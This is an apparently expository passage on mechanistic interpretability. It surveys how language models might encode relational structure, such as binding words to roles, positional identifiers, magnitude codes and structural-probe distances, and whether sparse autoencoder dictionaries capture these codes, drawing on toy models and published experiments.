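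It still falls short of a fully reusable representation, because "jar" needs its own echo. The echoes share the matrix $A$, but a dictionary contains only directions. A researcher might be able to recover $A$ afterwards. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence for this kind of binding, and would let researchers treat thousands of separate "attaches to" features as one family.

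Echoes also make clamping harder to interpret. Changing the reading of the painter sentence from "box" to "lid" requires lowering $A\mathbf{v}_{\text{box}}$ and $B\mathbf{v}_{\text{lid}}$ and raising $A\mathbf{v}_{\text{lid}}$ and $B\mathbf{v}_{\text{box}}$. Raising only the "attaches to 'lid'" feature would leave a vector with two head words, which may never have occurred in training. A null result would then be weak evidence that the feature doesn't express attachment.

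Wattenberg and Viégas describe a related problem, in which the best direction for predicting a property differs from the best one for controlling it. In their example, a researcher trains a probe for toxic text on the last token of each prompt, using a model with the previous-token layer described earlier. If that token is a harmless function word, the probe will pick up the echo $A\mathbf{v}_{\text{tox}}$. The toxicity of the next word may depend more on $\mathbf{v}_{\text{tox}}$ itself, so subtracting the echo might have little effect on it.

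Additive binding can also store whole trees. Wattenberg and Viégas give each parent with two children the vector $M_1\mathbf{c}_1 + M_2\mathbf{c}_2$ and repeat this up the tree. A word three links down is therefore multiplied by three matrices. There are $2^3 = 8$ such products, so every word could have eight echoes at that depth alone. A model that stores each attachment at the dependent word avoids this growth, because the vector there has to hold only one link.

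### Multiplying word vectors by role vectors

An older proposal gives each role a vector of its own instead of a matrix. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, introduced tensor product representations, which treat a structure as a set of slots (roles) and the items in them (fillers). As the later paper *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* explains, each unit of the network computes the product of one feature of the role and one feature of the filler. If $\mathbf{f}$ is a word's vector and $\mathbf{r}$ a role's vector, all these products together form a table of numbers, $\mathbf{f}\mathbf{r}^\top$. The whole structure is the sum of the tables for its filler-role pairs:

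$$E = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \mathbf{r}_i^\top$$

The step that recovers a word from this sum is called unbinding. It uses a vector $\mathbf{u}_j$ whose dot product is 1 with role $j$ and 0 with every other role. Multiplying the table by it removes everything except the word in that role:

$$E\mathbf{u}_j = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i (\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j) = \mathbf{f}_j$$

Suitable unbinding vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular. Take $\mathbf{f}_{\text{lid}} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{f}_{\text{box}} = (0, 1)$ as the words, and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{head}} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{other}} = (1, 1)$ as the roles. If the lid has the crack, the sum is

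$$E = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unbinding vector for the head word is $(1, -1)$, and multiplying $E$ by it gives $(1, 0)$, the vector for "lid". If the nouns swap roles, the same multiplication gives $(0, 1)$, the vector for "box".

A table is larger than the vectors it combines, so a network using this scheme would have to compress the table into an ordinary activation vector. Wattenberg and Viégas note that tensor products don't map onto current architectures in any obvious way, and that the evidence for them was mixed at the time. A study of the image-and-text model CLIP had largely negative results, while some recurrent networks showed signs of tensor-product structure.

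### From $m$ features to $m^2$, or only to a few times $m$

How many features a dictionary needs for tensor products depends on what counts as a role. Suppose first that both sides can be anything, as when a model binds the modifier "crack" directly to the head word "box". Each side is a sparse sum of the same $m$ features, $\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{y} = \sum_j b_j \mathbf{v}_j$. Writing $\pi$ for the compression into an activation vector, which Wattenberg and Viégas take to be linear, the stored vector is

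$$\pi(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{y}^\top) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, \pi(\mathbf{v}_i \mathbf{v}_j^\top).$$

Every combination of $i$ and $j$ has its own direction, so there are $m^2$ possible features. This is the code with one feature per pair of words, which required 100 million features in the earlier count. The pairs too rare for a dictionary to learn are the dark matter described earlier. Wattenberg and Viégas use "dark matter" for any information that a model represents but feature-finding methods miss. That could include a code that links words using arbitrary identifier vectors, which have no fixed meaning for a feature to match.

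The count is far lower when the roles are few and fixed. If $\mathbf{r}_j$ is always the same vector, multiplying a word by it and compressing the result is a fixed linear operation on the word. In other words, there is a matrix $A_j$ such that

$$\pi(\mathbf{f}\,\mathbf{r}_j^\top) = A_j \mathbf{f}.$$

This is again additive matrix binding, with one matrix per role. With $m$ words and $k$ roles, the dictionary needs $km$ features. For example, 10,000 words and three roles require 30,000 features.

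A few fixed roles are enough to represent attachment at the token "crack", since the vector only has to distinguish the head word from the other candidates. They may not be enough for a single vector that summarises a whole sentence. For "the lid with a crack and the box with a dent", using the roles "modified noun" and "modifying noun", the sum contains "lid" and "box" in one role and "crack" and "dent" in the other. It would be the same if the lid had the dent and the box had the crack. To distinguish these cases, the model could number the roles, so that "first modified noun" goes with "first modifying noun", or it could bind word to word and have to handle the $m^2$ combinations.

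### A toy transformer with a known circuit

Researchers can test these ideas most directly in a model small enough to understand completely. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) trained one and compared its internal workings with the features SAEs found in it. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a project member, gives most of the details.

The model has two layers with two attention heads each, no feedforward layers and activation vectors of 256 numbers. Each prompt lists five to eight facts and ends with a query about one of them. In words, the facts might include that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in London, and the query might be where Alice lives. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. The query gives the relation before the entity, the reverse of their order in the facts, so the model couldn't succeed just by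 continuing a repeated sequence. After training on 16 million examples, it answered every test prompt correctly.

The model stores each fact at its comma. One of the two first-layer heads writes an "address" there, which combines the first entity and the relation (Alice, lives in), and the other writes the "payload", which is the answer (Paris). Linear probes recovered the entity, the relation and their combination from the address head's output with 100% accuracy. They recovered the payload perfectly from the payload head's output and not at all from the address head's.

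To see how the model builds an address, the researchers averaged the address head's output for each of 1,000 entity-relation pairs. They then tried to rebuild each average from a shared mean, one vector for the entity and one for the relation:

$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{u}_e + \mathbf{w}_r$$

This accounted for 99.8% of the variance between pairs. The lowest cosine similarity between a real address and its rebuilt version was 0.992 (1 means the same direction), so the model had not learned 1,000 unrelated addresses.

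The model's architecture partly explains the fit. A head in the first layer can only output a weighted sum of transformed token vectors, so its output is additive whenever its attention weights stay roughly the same from pair to pair. The address also doesn't test whether the model can preserve order, because an entity and a relation are different kinds of item and even a plain sum would distinguish them. The part of the model closest to matrix binding is the split between the heads, which separates the entity in the question from the entity in the answer.

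The second layer finds the answer by comparing the query with the address at each comma. Both of its heads gave the correct comma the highest score in every test prompt. To test whether the addresses cause the model's choice, the researchers copied an address matching the query onto the wrong fact, and the model no longer clearly favoured either fact. When they also corrupted the address of the right fact, the model switched to the wrong answer. On average, the right answer's score went from 24.46 above the wrong answer's to 24.49 below it.

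### What the dictionary scores mean

The researchers trained SAEs with 1,024 features and a limit of eight active on average, one on the address head's output and one on the full vector at the comma after the first layer. These reconstructed about 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, respectively. They then looked for the single feature that best matched each entity, relation, payload or address, and scored the match by F1 over tokens.

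| What the feature should match | Where | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head's output | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head's output | 0.778 |
| Payload | Full vector at the comma | 0.958 |
| Joint address (entity and relation) | Full vector at the comma | 0.195 |

A linear probe found the joint address with 100% accuracy in the same vectors on which the SAE scored 0.195. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* presents this as an example of a representation that the model uses and a probe can read, but an SAE doesn't cleanly expose. *Investigating Relational Composition* is more cautious, calling it a small example of the dark-matter concern, "not a full dark-matter result".

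The low joint score is weak evidence for that concern. If an address is the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, an ideal dictionary should contain a feature for each entity and each relation, and none for their combinations. The score such a dictionary would get can be estimated. The payload has 100 possible values. If the first entity comes from the same 100, the 1,000 pairs imply ten relations. A perfect feature for Alice would be active on all of Alice's addresses, of which a tenth involve "lives in". As a detector for the joint address, it would find every case but be right only one time in ten:

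$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.18$$

The reported score of 0.195 is close to what a dictionary would score if it had a perfect feature for each part but none for their combinations. The comparison with the probe is also uneven, because a probe can detect "Alice, lives in" by adding evidence for Alice to evidence for "lives in", while the F1 test allows only one feature.

The scores for the parts are more troubling. Entities and relations each have their own component in the address, and a probe reads them perfectly, yet the best single features reach only 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. Feature splitting could explain some of this. If two features each covered half of Alice's addresses and nothing else, each would score only 0.67, although together they would identify her perfectly. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that the model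 still solves the task perfectly when it runs on the reconstructions, so the SAE keeps the relation but spreads it over features that are hard to read one at a time.

The number of active features may be part of the cause. An address has two varying parts, but the SAE could use eight features on average. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that also used 11 recovered all of them. With 18 it mixed some together, though many remained correct, and with five every feature was a mixture. Yet with five active, the trained SAE reconstructed the data better than a dictionary of the correct features, with an error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Good reconstruction in the toy transformer is therefore not evidence that the SAE found the right features. Repeating the toy transformer experiment with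 two or three active features would be a useful check.

The sparsity penalty from the first section also gives reason to doubt that training favours separate features for the parts. Suppose an address is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, while one joint feature pointing along the sum incurs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and reconstructs the address equally well. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this with two sets of two features. Their SAEs mostly learned the four combinations, often even when 75% of the examples contained just one feature. They expect SAEs to learn the true parts when the sets are large, because each combination then becomes rare.

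An SAE's size and settings also affect whether it learns joint features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six features, one per colour and one per shape, while a larger one may have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". When they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first, it often broke them into parts. A feature for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The toy transformer's SAE had room for all 1,000 addresses, but it didn't need joint features to stay within its limit of eight active features, because separate features used only two. With a limit of one, training would have strongly favoured joint features, and the score of 0.195 might have been much higher without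 any change in the transformer.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested more generally where SAEs fall short. They also used artificial data with known features, and tested on combinations withheld from training. SAEs did poorly, and many of their learned directions were substantially wrong. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse code for each vector helped little when it still used the SAE's directions. With the true directions, the slower method supported about 97% accuracy on a simple classification task with the withheld combinations, even with 10,000 features. The difficulty was in learning the directions, not in using them to represent a new combination. That fits the toy transformer's scores, although nobody has run the same test on it.

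### Word-in-role features for whole sentences

Zhang and McCoy looked for filler-role structure in much larger models. They generated every sentence of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]" from 77 occupations and five verbs, such as "the actor will see the chef". That gives

$$77 \times 5 \times 77 = 29{,}645$$

sentences. A dictionary with one feature per sentence would need 29,645 features, whereas one with a feature for each word in each role needs only $77 + 5 + 77 = 159$. Three of those are enough to specify any sentence.

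They studied three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector for uses such as search, and three language models. For the language models they took the final layer's vector at the full stop, since earlier work, including *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), had found that this token captures the content of the sentence before it. They then fitted a formula that builds each vector from tensor products:

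$$\mathbf{h} \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\left(\mathbf{f}_{\text{subj}}\mathbf{r}_{\text{subj}}^\top + \mathbf{f}_{\text{verb}}\mathbf{r}_{\text{verb}}^\top + \mathbf{f}_{\text{obj}}\mathbf{r}_{\text{obj}}^\top\right) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens the table into one long vector, and $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ map it to the model's activation space. An occupation has the same vector $\mathbf{f}$ whether it is the subject or the object.

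This formula gives a sparse dictionary without further training. To get the value of the feature "actor as subject", one approximately reverses $W$ to recover the table, unbinds the subject role, and takes the dot product of the result with the vector for "actor". These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single encoder direction and a constant, followed by the usual ReLU. Zhang and McCoy built all 159 features this way and compared them with an ordinary TopK SAE and a supervised SAE trained with labels for the three word-role pairs in each sentence.

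The table shows how much of the variance the formula explained in new sentences, and the average "quality" of the features in each dictionary. Quality is the probability that a feature is more active on a random sentence that contains its word in its role than on one that doesn't, so 50% is chance.

| Model | Variance explained by the formula | Quality, ordinary SAE | Quality, supervised SAE | Quality, built from the formula |
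|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 94.0% | 72.5% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 91.6% | 92.6% | 97.3% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 90.0% | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 70.5% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B (language model) | 64.4% | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language model) | 74.2% | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

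The formula fits the embedding models better than the language models, where it leaves between a quarter and just over a third of the variance unexplained. Zhang and McCoy suggest this is because language models aren't trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop. Even in the language models, the 159 features separate the word-role pairs almost perfectly. The supervised results show that a dictionary of word-in-role features exists for all six models. Ordinary training came close to finding this dictionary in some models and clearly failed to find it in ModernBERT.

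Quality is a more lenient measure than the F1 score used for the toy transformer, and the two can't be compared directly. Quality only measures ranking, so a feature can be active on every sentence and still score 100% if it is more active on the right ones. For the ordinary SAEs, Zhang and McCoy gave each feature the label it matched best and averaged over features. That average doesn't show how many of the 159 word-role pairs had a good feature. The ordinary SAEs also used from 8 to 128 active features, although only three word-role pairs vary in each sentence. If the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso carry over, the extra active features could explain some of the mixing.

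Zhang and McCoy ran two further experiments to test whether the roles are reusable. In one, they refitted the formula to the embedding models, leaving out every sentence with any of seven nouns as subject or any of seven others as object. They then used it to predict the vectors for the omitted sentences, although it had been fitted to each of these nouns only in the other role. The formula explained 95.1% of the variance, compared with 97.3% for new sentences with familiar pairs of word and role. A word's contribution as a subject is thus largely predictable from its contribution as an object, as it should be if the model combines a word vector with a role vector.

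The other experiment tested whether the structure affects a language model's output. The prompt gave a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the", and the model had to supply "linguist". Researchers normally change the answer by copying in an activation vector from a run with a different subject. Zhang and McCoy instead used the formula to calculate the change that a new subject should make. The effects of the two methods correlated at 0.9998 or higher across layers and token positions in all three language models.

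None of this tests attachment, because the sentence frame is fixed. In all 29,645 sentences, the subject and the object both depend on the verb. The subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so a feature for "actor as subject" could equally be a feature for "actor as second word". Zhang and McCoy leave more varied structures, such as syntax trees, to future work.

A frame like the painter sentence, with a preceding sentence to settle the reading, would supply the missing contrast. With 77 nouns in each of its three noun slots and two readings, there would be $2 \times 77^3 = 913{,}066$ combinations. The 231 features for a noun in a slot would be the same under both readings, so something else in the vector would have to distinguish the readings. If the model stored the head word by additive binding, the dictionary would need up to 77 more features, such as "attaches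 to 'box'". If the model stored the head word's location instead, two features would be enough, one for the nearer noun and one for the farther, and clamping either should work for any choice of nouns.

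## Relations stored as references, magnitudes or distances

A token's vector can record an attachment by holding a reference to the head word, such as its position in the text, rather than a copy of the word. A model could also record the attachment in the relative strengths of features that are present anyway, or in the distance between two tokens' vectors.

### Pointers and identifiers

Wattenberg and Viégas compare the simplest reference to a pointer in software, which stores the location of some data instead of the data. If $\mathbf{p}_j$ is the vector for position $j$ and $A$ is a matrix that marks the relation, the vector at token $i$ becomes

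$$\mathbf{x}_i + A\mathbf{p}_j.$$

In the painter sentence, "lid" is the fourth word and "box" the seventh, so "crack" would receive $A\mathbf{p}_4$ or $A\mathbf{p}_7$. A dictionary could learn one feature per position, and each would work for any noun. But putting "The box has a crack" before the sentence moves the nouns to positions 9 and 12, so different features would have to represent the same structure. A text of several thousand words would need several thousand features. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study in which some attention heads seem to move positional information in this way to connect an entity with facts about it elsewhere in the text.

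An identifier instead puts matching marks on both tokens, much as two database tables can share a customer number. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of this in Meta's LLaMA models and in Pythia, a family of open models. Their main task gives each of several people a country and then asks which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the vector for person $e$ in the $k$-th fact, and the vector for country $a$ in the same fact, are each the sum of a content vector and an identifier:

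$$\Gamma_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

To answer a question about a person, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches.

Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a dictionary could fail to capture relations stored this way. Matching only requires different identifiers to be far apart within one text, so they could be effectively random from one text to the next. Suppose the crack is in the lid in two texts, and "box" carries the identifier (0, 1) in both. "Lid" and "crack" both carry (1, 0) in the first text and (−1, 0) in the second. In each text, the dot product of the identifiers is 1 for "crack" and "lid" and 0 for "crack" and "box". But a feature computed at "crack" alone receives opposite identifiers in the two texts, although the reading is the same. If identifiers are random, no direction at "crack" correlates with either reading.

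Feng and Steinhardt's experiments are good evidence against this worst case. They estimated the difference between the first and second identifiers by averaging over 500 samples. If the identifiers were random, these differences would mostly cancel out. But when they used the averages to swap the two countries' identifiers, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model matched each person with the other's country. Its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Swapping the people's identifiers had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 0.97. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

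The identifiers also carried over between tasks. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between identifiers, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added differences estimated from another task. Differences from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 0.71 and those from a task about fruit raised it to 0.80, compared with 0.88 for differences from the original task. Differences from short biographies raised it only to 0.47. In one question-answering task, the model didn't use identifiers but a different mechanism, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

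### Identifiers that count

The identifiers are probably stable because they follow the order in which a text mentions things. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B on texts that place seven objects in seven boxes. They found a direction in the middle layers along which the vectors for the box labels lined up by order of mention, whatever the labels were.

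They then moved the first box's vector along this direction. One of their texts lists coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, with the coffee in the first box. After one step the model predicted the stone for that box, after two steps the map, after three the map again and after four the string. Dai and colleagues suggest that the repeats and skips occur because each identifier covers a range on a continuous scale, so a fixed step can stay within a range or jump over one. On average, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list.

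*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this reliance on order, regardless of content, as a common finding. But the code may not be perfectly stable. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the part of the activation space used for binding shifts from one context to another, although the mappings between contexts have a consistent structure. A dictionary feature has one fixed direction, so it would match such a code only approximately.

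The argument about randomness would not apply to a small set of identifiers meaning "first", "second" and "third". If "crack" carried the identifier for the second candidate noun, a feature for that identifier could be reused for any pair of nouns.

However, it isn't clear that models number nouns in this way. The experiments used lists of separate facts, and *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) finds that the address a question carries is a count of facts rather than of the entities mentioned. "Lid" and "box" occur in the same clause, so the model might give them the same number, and that number couldn't be used to tell which of them has the crack.

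### Several references at once

Order also becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran a model on one text, copied its vector at the last token of the question, and pasted it into a run on another text. They chose the texts so that different kinds of reference would lead to different answers:

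| | 1st fact | 2nd fact | 3rd fact | 4th fact | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | What does Ann love? |
| Pasted into | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | What does Tim love? |

If the copied vector refers to the second fact, the model should now answer "jam". If it refers to Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it points to the answer's own token, "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

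They found positional, lexical and reflexive signals. With 20 facts, Google's Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last facts. For facts in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring facts. The lexical and reflexive signals were sharper and partly made up for this. A formula that combined all three signals matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all 20 answers as equally likely.

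To check that the reflexive signal wasn't just the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the vector from a text whose answer was "cod" into a second text that didn't contain that word. The model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had looked up the answer.

Because of the mask, word order determines which of the other two signals a model can use. The vector at "crack" can hold information about the earlier word "box", which would support a lexical answer to "What does the box have?". Answering "What has the crack?" would need the reflexive mechanism, because the vector at "box" can't hold information about a later word.

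If attachment works similarly, a dictionary might contain an "attaches to the second noun" feature and an "attaches to 'box'" feature, both active at once. Clamping only one might change little, even if the model uses both, because the other would still indicate "box". Position should be more reliable for attachment than in these lists, because a phrase usually has only a few candidate head words, but this depends on the count restarting in each sentence. If it ran through a whole document, "lid" and "box" might be nouns 40 and 41, in the middle of the count, where positions are hard to tell apart.

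### What a feature for order would look like

None of these experiments on identifiers shows what a sparse dictionary would learn. Feng and Steinhardt used averages, Dai and colleagues used principal components, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole vectors. The closest test uses the toy transformer in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, but its addresses consist of a name and a relation, with no separate identifier.

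The form of an SAE limits which features are possible. Suppose the identifiers for the first, second and third nouns lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a straight line. Under the encoder formula given earlier, a feature's value before the ReLU changes at a constant rate along any straight line. A feature that is active for the second noun must therefore also be active for the first or the third. A single feature can be active for the second noun alone only if the identifiers follow a curve.

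A feature with its threshold at 1 would have the values 0, 1 and 2 for the three nouns, so its value would identify the head word exactly. Knowing only that the feature was active would rule out just the first noun.

### Relative magnitude

A model can also represent order without any identifiers, through how strongly each word contributes to a sum. *Order by Scale* found this in a small transformer with attention layers only. To store the ordered pair $(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})$, the model adds the two vectors with unequal weights:

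$$\mathbf{r} = \alpha\mathbf{x} + \beta\mathbf{y}, \qquad \alpha \neq \beta$$

For example, "lid" could be $\mathbf{x} = (1, 0)$ and "box" $\mathbf{y} = (0, 1)$, with a weight of 0.7 for the head word and 0.3 for the other noun. The sum is (0.7, 0.3) if the lid has the crack and (0.3, 0.7) if the box has it. An attention head outputs a weighted sum, so it could produce these sums at "crack" by attending more to the head word.

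This is a special case of additive binding in which the two matrices change only a vector's length. Because the directions stay the same, there are no echo features, and the dictionary needs only the ordinary features for "lid" and "box", which are active under both readings. A researcher who listed the active features at "crack" would get the same list for both readings and might conclude that the dictionary did not capture the attachment.

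The F1 score used for the toy transformer could give the same false impression. Suppose the two readings are equally common and the researcher tests whether the "lid" feature detects attachment to "lid", counting any value above zero as a detection. The feature finds every case but is right only half the time, so it scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67,$$

the same as a feature that is always active. With a cut-off of 0.5 it would score 1. Zhang and McCoy's measure of quality, which compares values instead of counting activations, would also give it a perfect score.

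Even then, a fixed cut-off on one feature may not be enough. With three candidate nouns, the weights might be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the head word would fall below the cut-off of 0.5. Identifying the head then means finding the noun whose feature has the largest value, which requires comparing several features, though still at only one token.

A dictionary can also learn the comparison as a feature of its own. A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, trained SAEs on the same kind of toy model, whose task is to copy two inputs in order. In one SAE, the value of a single feature had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the features, the absolute correlation was below 0.004.

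Scaling this feature made the model swap the order of 49.8% of all its outputs, or 77.8% of those where the feature was active. Scaling a value of zero does nothing, so the two percentages imply that the feature was active for about 64% of outputs. A feature that common is unlikely to be specific to one pair of inputs, so it is a promising example of a reusable feature for a relation. But it is incomplete, because something else in the vector had to represent the order for the remaining 36% or so of outputs, where the feature was inactive.

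Clamping a graded feature to zero doesn't necessarily produce the other reading, because the feature may be above zero in both readings. Clamping it to a value typical of the other reading is the better test.

All of this evidence comes from a toy task, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for such codes in large language models to future work. But attention can easily produce these codes, and checking for them only requires recording feature values as well as which features are active.

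### Distance between two tokens

A relation might also appear only when one compares two vectors. The best-known evidence comes from the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It looks for a matrix $B$ such that, for any two words in a sentence,

$$\lVert B(\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j) \rVert^2 \approx d(i, j),$$

where $d(i, j)$ is the number of links between the words in the dependency tree. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, train it on parsed sentences by minimising

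$$\sum_s \frac{1}{n_s^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \, d_s(i,j) - \lVert B(\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j) \rVert^2 \, \right|,$$

where $n_s$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. The matrix maps each vector to 64 numbers. To predict a tree, the probe connects all the words using the smallest total distance. The result shows which words are linked, but not which one is the head word or what kind of relation they have.

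The probe's distance is a property of a pair of tokens because the formula uses only the difference between their vectors. Adding the same vector to every token in the sentence would leave all the distances unchanged, so the probe doesn't require any particular value at "crack" alone.

In a matching arrangement for the painter sentence, each link could be a step of length 1, perpendicular to the others, starting from "lid". The links from "lid" to "of" and from "of" to "box" would use the first two coordinates, and the links from the head word to "with" and from "with" to "crack" would use the last two.

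| Word | If the lid has the crack | If the box has the crack |
|---|---|---|
| lid | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| box | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| crack | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Under both readings, the squared distance from "crack" equals the number of links, which is 2 to its head noun and 4 to the other noun. In these coordinates, the vector at "crack" alone also differs between the readings. Its first two entries match those of the noun that has the crack, so they identify that noun. Wattenberg and Viégas similarly suggest that removing the direction for "adjective modifies noun" from the probe's space might leave an identifier shared by the adjective and its noun.

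So a feature measuring the first coordinate at "crack" could separate the two interpretations of this sentence. But the distances don't determine the coordinates, because rotating all the points together changes the coordinates without changing the distances. If a model used a different rotation for each sentence, the probe would work equally well, but no feature would keep its meaning from one sentence to the next, which is the same problem that random identifiers have.

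Directions tied to the type of relation would be stable, and Wattenberg and Viégas mention work suggesting that differences between vectors do encode relation types. But these directions can't be enough on their own. In "the lid of the box with the crack", if the lid has the crack, "of" and "with" are both prepositions attached to "lid", and "box" and "crack" are both objects of prepositions. With only one direction per relation type, "box" and "crack" would be at the same point, at a distance of 0 instead of 4. The vectors must also contain something that separates links of the same type, and whether that part is reusable is an open question.

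An accurate SAE would preserve the distances, because the difference between two reconstructions is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j = \sum_k \big(f_k(\mathbf{x}_i) - f_k(\mathbf{x}_j)\big)\,\mathbf{d}_k.$$

But every feature whose value differs between the two tokens can contribute to this sum, and ordinary training does not reward the SAE for concentrating the syntactic part in a few features. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore propose training dictionaries on the differences themselves.

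### Which relations the probe recovers

The structural probe recovers most links between words, but some kinds far more easily than others. Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes on five models using the Penn Treebank. At the best layer, the probe recovered 81.5% of the links from BERT's vectors, 77.6% from GPT-2's and 78.3% from those of GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters. When they scored 42 relations separately, fixed multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was painted", were among the easiest to recover, while adverbial clauses, such as those beginning with "because", were among the hardest.

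Part of the reason is the distance between the two words. Averaged over relations, recovery falls steeply over the first few words of separation and then levels off. For adjectives modifying nouns, 90% of links span at most two words. The 90% limit is seven words for links from a head word to a preposition, the kind that matters in the carpenter and painter sentences, and 17 words for adverbial clauses.

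Among relations with similar distances, the probe also did worse on those with more varied head words. Vigneaux and colleagues measured variety with a form of entropy that counts similar words as less varied than unrelated ones. The variety of the dependents had no comparable effect. The average distance, the spread of distances and the variety of head words together accounted for 74% of the variance between relations in BERT, and the pattern was similar in the other four models.

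This bears on whether the code is reusable, because a fully abstract representation of "attaches to the second noun back" should work equally well however varied the nouns are. Vigneaux and colleagues read their result as a limit on abstraction in language models. It could also be a limit of the probe, which has to fit every relation with a single matrix. The treebank is unlikely to explain the result, since a model trained on sentences with shuffled word order gave a recovery rate of only 9.3% and showed no such pattern. Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the models use the structure the probe finds.

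In left-to-right models, the probe can also miss attachments that depend on a later word. In GPT-2, the vectors at "cut", "beam" and "with" are the same in both carpenter sentences, so the distances between them are too. The probe will therefore tend to attach "with" to the same word in both, even if the model represents the correct attachment at the final noun. A better test would measure the distances from that noun. "Saw" should be two links from "cut" and three from "beam", and "notch" should be the reverse.

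## Features for depth and matching brackets

Hewitt and Manning also showed that a probe can recover a word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root of its sentence. Depth is a single number at each token, whereas distance is defined between two words, so a dictionary feature could represent depth directly. The depths in a string of brackets are enough to match every pair, but the depths in a sentence don't always determine which word each word attaches to.

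### Depth in a string of brackets

The depth at a symbol is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. For the string ( [ ] ) it runs as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Position of partner | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) notes that a closing bracket's depth is one lower than its partner's. The partner is the last opening bracket before it with that higher depth. The last symbol, at depth 0, pairs with the opening bracket at position 1. The closing brackets at positions 3 and 5 both have depth 1 but different partners, so a closing bracket's depth identifies its partner only when compared with the depths at other positions.

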